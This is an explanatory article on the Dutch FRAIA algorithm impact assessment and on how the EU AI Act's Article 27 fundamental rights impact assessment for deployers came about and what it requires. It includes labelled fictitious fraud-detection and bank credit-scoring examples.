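# FRAIA and the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment for deployers

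## The Dutch assessment and its English version, 2021–2022

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) is a list of 57 questions, with guidance on answering them, for Dutch government bodies that are considering an algorithm. It is meant to help them decide whether the algorithm's effects on people's fundamental rights are acceptable. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote the Dutch original, the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), in 2021. The English version is dated March 2022, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence. The Dutch assessment was in use more than two years before the Act became law. Article 27 of the Act requires certain organisations to assess the effects of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty is due to apply from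 2 December 2027, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

Fundamental rights are the basic entitlements that constitutions and treaties guarantee, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair trial. The Dutch title uses "human rights" where the English one uses "fundamental rights". Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants who evaluated completed assessments for the Interior Ministry, reserve "human rights" for rights in international treaties and "fundamental rights" for rights in a national constitution, but the distinction does not affect the method.

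Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a municipality that buys fraud-detection software is a deployer, and the company that sells it is a provider. High-risk systems are those in categories that the Act regulates strictly. The categories relevant to Article 27 are the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Many deployers already know the older data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires for risky processing of personal data.

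### Origin, and the attempt to make it compulsory

The childcare benefits scandal was the background to the Dutch debate. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, and its risk-scoring algorithm counted a foreign nationality against applicants. In April 2022, Utrecht University linked IAMA to the scandal in *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022), as did the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, in *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022). Both pieces were written after the tool existed, so they are better evidence of why members of parliament wanted a compulsory assessment than of why the ministry had commissioned the tool.

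The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned IAMA from Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a media scholar, and their colleagues Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan. All four worked at Utrecht University, as the university's Data School notes in *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*. The research firm Dialogic writes in *Development Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2022) that it developed the tool together with the university.

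The Dutch original dates from 2021, but the month is uncertain. Schäfer (2021), on his page *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)*, gives December 2021, while a later government letter links to the tool at a web address dated 25 February 2021. The English text cites a Dutch governance code from 30 April 2021, which is evidence against the February date, though the reference may be a later addition. The government announced the translation on 17 May 2022, in Digital Government's *Dutch Impact Assessment for Algorithms available in English* (2022).

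On 29 March 2022 two members of the Dutch lower house, Kauthar Bouchallikh of the green party GroenLinks and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66, called on the government to make the assessment compulsory before any use of algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz, 2022) also asked that public bodies publish the results where possible. The house adopted the motion on 5 April. ECNL welcomed the vote but urged lawmakers to go further by requiring an assessment whether or not the system counts as high-risk, publication of the findings in every case, and a similar duty in the EU's AI Act.

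A Dutch parliamentary motion is a request to the government and does not create a legal duty, although headlines in April 2022 suggested otherwise. The state secretary responsible, Alexandra van Huffelen, was sympathetic. In a letter of 24 May, the Interior Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), she suggested using IAMA to test central government systems with a high risk of human rights violations before they are built. She gave a fuller answer in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* of 7 October 2022. The cabinet agreed that a duty was desirable and was studying how to add one to existing obligations such as the DPIA. It wanted to consider this alongside the coming AI Act, whose draft contained a compulsory risk analysis similar to IAMA.

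Meanwhile, she was arranging with the ministries that they would carry out IAMA "or a similar instrument" for IT projects with high-risk algorithms, using the draft AI Act to decide what counted as high-risk. If a project threatened human rights, the ministry's chief information officer would have to give an opinion on it. The arrangement was much narrower than the motion. It covered only central government, though talks were under way with municipalities, provinces and water boards, and it left out algorithms that evaluate people but fall outside the high-risk categories.

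IAMA was not widely used under this arrangement. In June 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) complained in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* that government bodies still made little use of IAMA and the public algorithm register, and the house adopted her second motion, about putting new high-risk algorithms through both. Two and a half years later the ministry was still only recommending IAMA. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, wrote in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* of 18 December 2025 that he was exploring a more binding assessment for specific types of algorithm, and he promised the senate an answer before the end of 2026. No Dutch law therefore required Dutch bodies to use IAMA in these years, including in the fifteen projects that Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe in *FRAIA in action*.

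### What a team does with the 2022 text

The English version, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), is 99 pages long, with much of the space taken up by empty boxes for answers. Gerards and her co-authors describe it as a tool for discussion and decision-making. A government body should use it whenever it is considering developing, commissioning, buying, adjusting or using an algorithm, and can also use it to reflect on an algorithm already in operation. The team records its answers and the main considerations behind them so that the body can later account for its decision.

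FRAIA uses "algorithm" broadly, to cover both systems that learn patterns from data and fixed rules written by a person, such as a check on whether a driver has paid a parking fine in full. The tool therefore covers much ordinary government software, including software that most people wouldn't call AI.

A multidisciplinary team holds the discussion. FRAIA lists sixteen roles, from data scientist and data protection officer to communications specialist, and specifies under most questions who should be present. The project leader, the legal adviser and a domain expert, an employee who knows the field in which the algorithm will operate, take part throughout. Citizen panels and interest groups are listed only as "possibly" present, for a few topics about the algorithm's purpose and effects. They are not listed for the fundamental rights part, although FRAIA calls citizen involvement there desirable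 where possible and relevant. A team can therefore complete the whole assessment without meeting anyone whose rights are at stake. The commissioning client, the part of the organisation that wants the algorithm, is mainly responsible for carrying out the assessment.

The questions fall into four parts.

Part 1 has eight questions about why the body wants an algorithm. The team defines the problem, considers whether a non-digital solution would do, ranks its objectives, and names the public values that the algorithm would serve or damage. FRAIA calls for objectives specific enough to measure against later. An efficiency goal, for example, might be to cut the workload enough to reduce staff by four full-time posts. An algorithm is ruled out at this stage if it will affect people's lives or freedom without an adequate legal basis, or if the body has not settled who is responsible for what. The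 team also sketches an exit strategy, because organisations that have invested heavily in a project tend to feel that they cannot turn back.

Part 2 is the longest, with 23 questions on the data and the algorithm. The team examines the quality and security of the data and any bias in it. As an example of what can go wrong, FRAIA describes an image classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to tell grass from snow, because the photographs of wolves had snowy backgrounds. The team also records why it chose this type of algorithm, how often the algorithm errs and whether anyone can explain its results. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because if a test for a fatal disease is right 99% of the time, the remaining 1% may all be sick people who were declared healthy.

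The 19 questions of Part 3 concern use and supervision. FRAIA firmly states here that an algorithm as such has no undesired effects, and that harm always comes from how people apply it, from the context, or from the decisions they attach to its output. The team therefore works out which decisions will follow from a score and whether staff can responsibly depart from it. It also considers what happens if the body moves the system to a neighbourhood whose population differs from the training data, and how often someone will audit the system. The principle is debatable, since a biased dataset is a defect before anyone acts on it, but it does push the team to examine the office that will use the software as well as the software itself.

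Only Part 4, with seven of the 57 questions, deals specifically with fundamental rights. It draws on the answers to the 50 earlier questions so that the team need not repeat them. A team may also copy answers between a DPIA and FRAIA, but a DPIA cannot replace FRAIA, because DPIAs are mainly about personal data and an algorithm can harm people in other ways.

### The seven steps of the fundamental rights roadmap

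Part 4 is a "fundamental rights roadmap". The team first identifies every right that the algorithm may affect, then goes through the remaining steps separately for each one. The second half of the roadmap follows the proportionality test that European courts apply when a government restricts a right. It omits the usual question about a legal basis because the team has already answered it in Part 1.

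In **step 1**, the team identifies the rights the algorithm may affect. An annex sorts rights into four clusters: rights of the person (privacy, bodily integrity, social security), freedoms (expression, religion, association), equality rights and procedural rights. The team must always check equal treatment, data protection, and the rights to good administration and fair procedure, because most algorithms sort people into categories, many use personal data, and their workings are often hard to see from outside. Which other rights are relevant depends on the subject. For example, a system for detecting hate speech is likely to affect freedom of expression, and one that helps people find work may affect their autonomy.

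In **step 2**, the team checks whether specific legislation already fully regulates restrictions of the right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does this for personal data, so the team applies the GDPR, normally through a DPIA, instead of continuing with the remaining steps for that right. For equal treatment, the rules depend on the type of discrimination. Direct discrimination, where the difference in treatment depends on a protected ground such as race or gender, is lawful only under a closed list of statutory exceptions. Indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion such as language disproportionately affects a protected group, can be lawful if it is justified. The test for this roughly matches steps 3 to 7.

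In step 3, the team rates the seriousness of the interference by colour. Red marks a serious interference that needs compelling reasons, yellow a medium one that calls for due diligence, and green a lesser one that needs no special diligence. The rating depends on how close the interference comes to the core of the right, meaning the public value that the right expresses. For privacy rights, the core lies in values such as personal autonomy, dignity and integrity. FRAIA illustrates the scale with Covid-19 measures and freedom of movement. A full lockdown backed by fines is serious, a partial lockdown with fines for breaking certain rules is medium, and a duty to notify the authorities of an event is light. Urgent advice to wear a mask does not infringe the right.

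**Step 4, objectives.** The team copies in the objectives from Part 1 and uses them as the standard for all the steps that follow. If the algorithm cannot achieve them and affects a fundamental right, the body should in principle not use it.

In **step 5, suitability**, the team has to make a realistic forecast of whether the algorithm will work, which is an empirical question. It should weigh the cost of development and later audits against any savings, and compare the algorithm's predictions with the judgement of the professionals who do the job now. The algorithm isn't expected to be completely effective, but the colour determines how much proof the team needs. The investigation must be far more rigorous under red than under green, with yellow in between. Under red, a high expected number of false positives or false negatives may be reason enough to stop.

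In **step 6, necessity and subsidiarity**, the team looks for a less harmful way to reach the same objective. That could be a non-algorithmic method, another type of algorithm, or the same algorithm with safeguards. A second annex lists options, including trials on a limited dataset, regular audits, and sunset clauses that end the algorithm's legal authorisation on a set date. The team must run the roadmap again with any proposed safeguard in place and check that it reduces the interference, above all under red but also under yellow. If doubts about necessity remain under either colour, FRAIA says there is very good reason to consider dropping the algorithm. Under green, the team has more freedom to choose.

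**Step 7, balancing and proportionality.** An algorithm may be suitable and necessary and still interfere too much with fundamental rights. The more serious the interference, the weightier the objectives must be. Under red, an algorithm is acceptable only if its objectives are weighty, however well it would achieve them.

### An algorithm against social security fraud

The sample completed form uses an invented predictive algorithm for combating social security fraud. The case is explicitly presented as entirely fictitious, though a Dutch reader in 2022 would almost certainly have noticed its resemblance to the benefits scandal. The form lists three rights. Data protection drops out at step 2 because the GDPR applies and the DPIA deals with it, while the other two go through all the remaining steps.

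| Step | Indirect discrimination by national origin | Right to an effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Specific legislation | General Equal Treatment Act | General Administrative Law Act |
| 3. Seriousness | Red | Green |
| 4. Objectives | Combating fraud, good use of public resources, efficiency | The same |
| 5. Suitability | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Necessity | Yes, but only with mitigating measures | Yes, with extra attention to explanation and communication |
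| 7. Balance | No | Yes |

Discrimination gets a red rating because the algorithm would lead officials to check certain groups for fraud sooner than others, which can strongly stigmatise those groups. The distinction also follows national origin, which lawyers treat as a suspect ground. A decision based on such a ground, even indirectly, needs weighty reasons because these distinctions usually stem from prejudice or long-standing subordination. The harm comes close to a core value of equality rights, which is being treated as an equal.

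The algorithm then passes the tests of suitability and necessity but fails overall. Mitigating measures reduce the harm, but a protected group can still be heavily stigmatised, and FRAIA judges that the benefits do not outweigh this. Fighting fraud and spending public money well are respectable aims, but they do not suffice here. A more accurate model would not change the result as long as the stigma remained.

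The right to a remedy is rated green because the invented agency lets people challenge a decision and gives them enough transparency and explanation to do so. People often find it harder to know exactly what they are contesting when an algorithm is involved, but the authors consider this remaining harm minor. That rating depends heavily on the agency keeping its promises about explanation. It is also a little hard to reconcile with the red entry. In their guidance on step 1, the authors warn that people may not notice that an algorithm discriminates against them, and that they then struggle to prove it in court. An agency whose algorithm discriminates indirectly may therefore be weakening the remedy as well, which is easy to overlook in a form with a separate row for each right.

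A good score on one right does not compensate for a bad score on another. The exercise ends successfully only if the fundamental rights assessment is positive. Otherwise, the team must look for mitigating measures or alternatives and start again. In the fraud case, FRAIA has already taken mitigation into account, so the remaining options are a different method or no algorithm.

In the example, the discrimination entry under suitability reads "Yes because" followed by dots, although this is the step where a red code requires the most evidence. A team with a real fraud model would have to fill that gap with error rates and a comparison with human inspectors, and the example does not show what would be good enough.

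### Judgements without a formula

FRAIA openly leaves much to judgement. On the choice of colour, it states that "no objectively and unequivocally right answer can be given" to whether an algorithm touches the core of a right or its periphery. The priority is for the team to discuss the matter openly and explain its choice. On the final balance, FRAIA states that "it is not possible to formulate hard and objective criteria" for weighing rights against objectives. It also has no fixed rule for cases at step 6 in which an alternative is slightly less effective but less harmful to the right.

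This is a fair description of proportionality in general, since judges have no formula for it either. But unlike a judge, who is independent of the parties, a FRAIA team works for the body that wants the algorithm. This matters most at step 3, because the colour chosen there determines how strict the later steps are. If the agency in the fraud example had argued that an extra check is only a letter and a phone call, and had chosen yellow, it would have needed less proof that the algorithm works and less important objectives to justify it, and the same system might have passed. The tool's main protection against this is the written explanation of the colour, which helps most when someone outside the team can read it. Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for publication in the same motion as the duty itself, and by December 2025 the ministry was encouraging publication through the algorithm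 register.

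## How the European Parliament put an assessment into the AI Act, 2021–2023

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no FRIA and put most of the obligations on providers. A provider of a high-risk system would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. It would then have to show in a "conformity assessment" that the system met these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider would carry out this assessment itself.

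The Commission called deployers "users" and gave them a much shorter list of duties. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints that list next to the Parliament's later changes. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, make sure any input data they controlled was relevant, monitor the system and keep its logs. If they had reason to think it posed a risk, they had to stop using it and tell the provider or distributor. They also had to use the provider's information for a DPIA where data protection law already required one. A municipality could therefore have bought a compliant fraud-detection system and used it without the Act requiring the municipality to assess whom the system might harm in that town.

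Under the proposal, the provider's instructions had to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system might endanger fundamental rights, but no one had to check this general warning against the place where the system would operate.

### The campaign for a deployer's assessment

In November 2021, 123 civil society organisations signed a joint statement with nine recommendations for the Act. The Parliament had given the file to two lead committees, Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties (LIBE). Their draft report came out on 20 April 2022. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022) gives the coalition's assessment of that draft against the nine recommendations.

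ECNL published its own amendments one day before the Dutch lower house voted for a compulsory IAMA. ECNL's *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments* (2022) called for both providers and deployers to assess the effects of AI systems. Ordinary systems would need only a basic assessment and high-risk systems a detailed one, with a common method from the Commission.

In May 2022, a coalition that included European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and ECNL made a narrower proposal. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) would require assessments only from users of high-risk systems, but all of those users would have to publish them. The coalition's main argument was that a provider cannot judge the setting in which a customer will use its system. It also argued that people need published assessments to challenge a system that harms them, and that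 relying on providers would let large technology firms set the terms of public services. An undated version of *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* presents the same demands as legal text that a member of parliament could table.

Members tabled amendments very similar to the coalition's proposals. By June 2022 the two committees had some 3,000 amendments to the Act. One from the Greens would have required an assessment for each new deployment of a high-risk system, and it followed much of the coalition's wording. It is listed under 13 June on Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work. A member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) tabled a separate right "not to be subject to non-compliant AI systems", which on Parltrack matches the coalition's draft article word for word. Such copying is common in Brussels, and here it is good evidence of how the campaigners' language reached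 the Parliament.

The committees debated the amendments on 30 June. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that Brando Benifei, the Italian S&D member who led work on the file for IMCO, called the FRIA a crucial point that the Commission had left out. Several other political groups agreed.

### How much can a provider foresee?

The case for a FRIA depends heavily on the claim that providers cannot foresee where and how their systems will be used. *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), a legal opinion for the campaign group Avaaz, gives the fullest defence of this claim. It compares pairs of uses for the same technology. Software that predicts problem-solving skill might set the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs. A route planner might steer a farm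 vehicle or a self-driving ambulance. A chatbot might help with a wedding speech or talk to someone in a mental health crisis. In each pair, the first use has a low effect on fundamental rights and the second a high one, and only the deployer knows which use it intends.

These examples only weakly support the claim that a provider's assessment is insufficient. The AI Act classifies the systems in Annex III by their intended use, so a provider that sells software for sorting job applicants already knows how it will be used. The online game would not be high-risk. A convincing example has to keep the use constant and change only the setting.

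EDRi and its partners came closer with a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement and still produces disproportionate surveillance in a particular shopping centre. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, later gave better examples in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). One is a decision-support system that works acceptably in a public authority under normal conditions, but in a humanitarian emergency, stress can worsen the data, the officials' handling of the system and their biases. In another, a health screening programme, poor diagnostic instruments can multiply false results even if the AI works correctly. The provider could predict such problems in general terms, but it could hardly know how good the instruments are in a given hospital.

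The claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Providers can foresee the kinds of harm a high-risk use may cause, but they usually can't tell how likely or serious the harm will be in a particular office or neighbourhood. A deployer such as a municipality knows its residents but may know little about the model's errors, and Mantelero points out that a deployer cannot carry out a proper FRIA without information from the provider. This supports a second assessment on top of the provider's, which is roughly what ECNL had proposed.

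EDRi and its partners doubted that providers would have the expertise, resources and interest to look for harm in their own products. The same doubt applies to deployers that assess themselves, as FRAIA teams do. To address it, the coalition proposed publishing the assessments and consulting outsiders.

### Article 29a of the Parliament's position

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The vote was on the whole Act, so it is weak evidence of how many members cared about the FRIA. Greens/EFA took credit for the safeguards on deployment in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), though Benifei's group had also pressed for an assessment.

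The new Article 29a covered every deployer of an Annex III system, public or private, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. Before first use, the deployer had to assess the system's effects "in the specific context of use". The assessment had to contain at least:

- the purpose for which the deployer will use the system;
- the geographic area and period of use;
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect;
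- verification that the use complies with EU and national law on fundamental rights;
- the reasonably foreseeable impact on fundamental rights;
- specific risks of harm to marginalised people or vulnerable groups;
- the reasonably foreseeable harm to the environment;
- a detailed plan for mitigating the harms that the deployer has identified;
- the governance system, including human oversight, complaint handling and redress.

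During the assessment, the deployer had to notify the national supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders. It also had to involve representatives of the affected groups "to best extent possible", including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, social partners and data protection agencies, and give them six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could skip this step, and public authorities could be exempt in certain exceptional cases.

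Only public authorities and "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that EU competition rules single out, had to publish a summary of the results in the EU's public database. The coalition had wanted every deployer that went ahead to publish. It had also wanted a new assessment for each deployment, but Article 29a applied to the first use and let deployers reuse earlier assessments in similar cases, including those by providers. A deployer had to do a new assessment if it later found that the listed criteria were no longer met.

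If the deployer could not identify a detailed plan to mitigate the risks, it had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay. This was the strongest part of the article, but a deployer with a detailed plan could go ahead without having to ask whether the remaining harm was acceptable. The coalition's draft had asked for "adequate" steps and an estimate of how effective they would be.

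In FRAIA's hypothetical example, a fraud algorithm fails the Dutch test because of stigma that remains even after mitigation. Under Article 29a, by contrast, a mitigation plan would have satisfied the stopping rule, and the agency would have had to notice the problem when it verified compliance with fundamental rights law. A careful lawyer would consider proportionality at that step, but a hurried official might write "yes" without considering it.

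### Where the Dutch tool appears

The debate over the Act up to December 2023 contains only a few documented references to the Dutch tool, most of them from campaigners who wanted to show that a duty on deployers was realistic. ECNL's amendments of April 2022 linked to IAMA as an example of member states' willingness to regulate users of AI, alongside a German study on discrimination. Later that month, ECNL called the Dutch parliamentary vote a precedent.

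EDRi and its partners made the same point in May, but they overstated it by writing that IAMA "requires" public authorities to carry out assessments. The tool was voluntary. They also quoted State Secretary van Huffelen's speech in Brussels on 30 March 2022. She asked whether it was enough for the AI Act to make developers assess certain risks and for privacy law to make deployers assess privacy risks, and she offered the Dutch tool as something broader. Her speech is the clearest case of the Dutch government itself presenting the tool in the European debate.

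In a footnote to his August 2023 opinion, Lawrence-Archer used FRAIA differently, arguing that the Dutch government would hardly have developed a separate fundamental rights assessment if it thought the DPIA already covered those rights. The inference is reasonable and fits FRAIA's guidance on DPIAs.

Two of FRAIA's authors, Schäfer and Muis, also presented it in the Parliament, at a Greens/EFA event on fundamental rights in the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who followed the Act for her group in IMCO, invited them. Van Huffelen and Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister, spoke there too. According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*, the researchers explained FRAIA "for inspiration" for the Act's assessment. The event was organised by a political group and was not a committee hearing. It took place while the Parliament and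 the Council were negotiating the final text, so it could have influenced the compromise but came too late to influence Article 29a.

The wording of Article 29a suggests that it drew on the civil society coalition's draft rather than on the Dutch tool, which neither the article nor the Greens' amendment names. The requirement to outline the "intended geographic and temporal scope", the environmental element, the six-week period and the list of bodies to consult all appear in the coalition's draft. The governance element matches the Greens' amendment word for word and has the same letter, (j), although the adopted list has no point (i).

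Article 29a lacks FRAIA's distinctive features: a rating of how serious an interference is, a search for a less harmful alternative and a final balancing. The Greens' amendment referred to "proportionality and necessity", but those tests are common to European rights law, so they are not evidence of borrowing from FRAIA. Campaigners used FRAIA to argue for a duty to carry out assessments, but there is no comparable evidence that anyone used it to draft that duty.

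### Objections and the compromise of December 2023

The Parliament now had to agree a text with the Council, which represents the member states, in talks that the Commission also attended. The main objection to a FRIA was that it would duplicate existing or planned duties. Lawrence-Archer and Avaaz described the opponents' case in order to rebut it, so the actual case may have been stronger than their version.

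According to Lawrence-Archer, opponents argued that the DPIA already covered fundamental rights, that providers' risk management would catch the remaining problems, and that authorities could deal with incidents once someone reported them. He replied that incident reports come after the harm, and that providers lack the deployer's knowledge of the setting. He also argued that because the DPIA duty depends on personal data, police could use anonymous crime statistics to decide where to send patrols, and so over-police minority neighbourhoods, without needing a DPIA.

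He also noted that a tool for scheduling job interviews would be high-risk under the draft Act but would probably not require a DPIA. The example also supports the opposing argument, because it is hard to see why an interview scheduler needs a full FRIA.

Lawrence-Archer found that even where a DPIA is compulsory, guidance from the French and Irish data protection authorities concentrated on data security and confidentiality. He acknowledged that he could not prove that DPIAs neglect other rights, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs. Mantelero reached a similar view of DPIA practice and added that the format leads assessors to justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about other rights. Article 29a already dealt with much of the overlap between the DPIA and the fundamental rights impact assessment by having deployers carry out the two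 together.

The other objection was cost. Avaaz's *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* (2023) replied that a deployer would only have to build on the provider's work, and that finding problems early would save money on lawsuits and reputational damage. Avaaz had also polled 800 people working in Spanish SMEs, and 85.2% supported a compulsory assessment before companies deploy high-risk AI. But the respondents were not necessarily the people who would pay for it, and Avaaz did not estimate what a FRIA would cost. It also conceded that lawmakers could restrict the duty to the highest-risk uses, such as medicine, policing and border control.

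Academics tried to stop the Parliament's version of the assessment from being weakened. On 12 September 2023 the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre, published an appeal with over 110 signatories, according to Chatterjee's *EU AI Act* (2023). By the end of the month the appeal had more than 150 signatories, and ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, quoted their call to keep and strengthen the Parliament's version for both public and private institutions. According to DPIALab, a Brussels research group, they wanted clear criteria, disclosure of the results, a role for affected people and the involvement of independent public authorities. On 28 September more than sixty organisations, including Amnesty International, sent the legislators a separate letter, which Agence Europe covered in *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*.

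In December 2023, the negotiators reached a compromise that kept the FRIA but applied it to far fewer deployers. A presentation on FRAIA from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, quotes the new wording, which covers bodies governed by public law, private operators providing public services, and deployers of two specific kinds of Annex III system. Mantelero identifies these two kinds in the final law as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to select staff would have needed a FRIA under the Parliament's text, but normally does not under the compromise.

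Mantelero attributes the narrower scope to pressure from the Council and the Commission, and the loss of detail to an attempt to reduce the burden on deployers. He considers that attempt mistaken because deployers must still protect fundamental rights and now have less guidance on how to do so. As ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* explains, the Act now only encourages consultation, in its preamble. Only public authorities must now publish a summary.

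| Issue | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final compromise | Result for the Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment by deployers | Compulsory before first use | Compulsory before first use | Won |
| Deployers covered | All Annex III uses except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance | Mostly lost for the private sector |
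| Affected groups | Involvement as far as possible, with six weeks to respond; SMEs exempt | Encouragement only | Lost |
| Mitigation | Detailed plan, or no use | No explicit duty to refrain from use | Lost |
| Publication | Summary from public authorities and gatekeepers | Summary from public authorities; police and migration entries not public | Partly won |

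## What Article 27 requires, from the 2024 law to the 2026 draft template

The compromise of December 2023 became Article 27 of the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* prints its five paragraphs as adopted in 2024. Paragraph 1 sets out who must carry out a FRIA and what it must contain. The others cover timing, notification, the DPIA and the template. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, later rewrote paragraphs 4 and 5.

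### Who must carry out a FRIA

A deployer can come under Article 27 because of what it is or because of the system it uses.

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess any high-risk system in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic or the water supply. A municipality that ranks benefit claims by risk is covered, and so is a state school that uses AI to decide on admissions. The boundary is less clear for private organisations. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas of public service. A company that runs a hospital under a public contract clearly fits, but a private clinic without public patients is a harder case.

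Any deployer, public or private, must also carry out a FRIA if it uses a system from point 5(b) or 5(c) of Annex III. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The duty depends on the system, not on the deployer's line of business. A furniture shop that runs its own AI credit check before offering instalments would be covered, while a car insurer that uses AI only to price car insurance would not. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes this group more narrowly, as financial and insurance institutions.

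A deployer does not have to do a FRIA if its system is not high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document that conclusion. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so credit scoring remains high-risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and warned that without more guidance on classification the Act could have loopholes in practice (FRA, 2025). Such a loophole would be a problem for the FRIA, because the provider's judgement about its own product can remove the deployer's duty.

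### The six elements, worked through for a bank loan

Paragraph 1 lists six elements, (a) to (f). Some compliance guides get this wrong, including Agent Liability EU, which counts seven and refers to points (a) to (g).

Suppose a bank near a national border buys a system to score personal loan applicants. The bank and its figures are invented.

Element (a) is a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose. The bank would explain that applicants fill in an online form and that the system estimates how likely each is to default. It would add that it automatically accepts the applicants with the best scores, rejects those with the worst, and passes the middle fifth to a loan officer. If the provider intended the system for personal loans only, the bank could not start using it for farm mortgages just by adding them to the description.

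Element (b) covers the period and frequency of use. The bank might write that it will use the system for three years from January 2028, on about 200 applications a day.

For (c), the deployer identifies the categories of people and groups that its use is likely to affect "in the specific context". This bank should probably mention recent arrivals with a short local credit history, seasonal workers with uneven incomes, and partners who depend on a loan they did not apply for. "Loan applicants" alone would be too general.

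Element (d) is the centre of the assessment. The deployer must set out the specific risks of harm to the groups in (c), taking into account the information that the provider has to supply under Article 13. Suppose the provider reports that the system wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants overall, but 9% of those with less than three years of local credit history. The bank also knows that a third of its applicants are recent arrivals, which the provider does not know. It should therefore list both wrongful refusal of credit and indirect discrimination by ethnic origin as risks.

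The bank does not have to rate how likely or how serious these harms are, because (d) has no scale. Deployers can find one in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which sets out a method for EU-funded researchers. The Commission published it with a notice that it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. With such a scale, the bank would have to state how serious the discrimination risk is, and could not offset it with strong data security.

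Under (e), the deployer describes how it will implement human oversight, according to the provider's instructions. The bank would explain that trained loan officers decide the middle fifth of cases and may overrule the score. If it were honest, it would also disclose that no one reviews the automatic rejections, where the 9% error rate causes most of its harm. But (e) requires only a description, so the bank can meet the requirement even if its oversight is weak.

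Finally, (f) covers the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The bank might promise a human review within ten days for any rejected applicant who complains, check rejection rates every quarter, and name a manager with the power to switch the system off. These measures all respond to harm after it happens. The bank could prevent much of that harm by sending every recent arrival's application to a loan officer from the start, but (f) does not explicitly require this.

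The bank has completed all six elements without deciding whether a 9% error rate for recent arrivals is acceptable. Paragraph 1 contains neither an explicit proportionality test nor the check for compliance with fundamental rights law that the Parliament had put in Article 29a.

A reasonable reply to this criticism is that other laws already contain the test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows public bodies applying EU law to limit rights only where this is necessary and proportionate. A DPIA must assess whether the data processing is necessary and proportionate, and discrimination law applies to the bank whatever its FRIA contains. Completing a FRIA therefore does not make an unlawful system lawful. But an advance assessment is meant to find problems before a court does, and here the bank's staff would have to think of the decisive question themselves. The reply is also weaker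 for banks and insurers than for public bodies, since the Charter is addressed mainly to public authorities.

### First use, updates and notification

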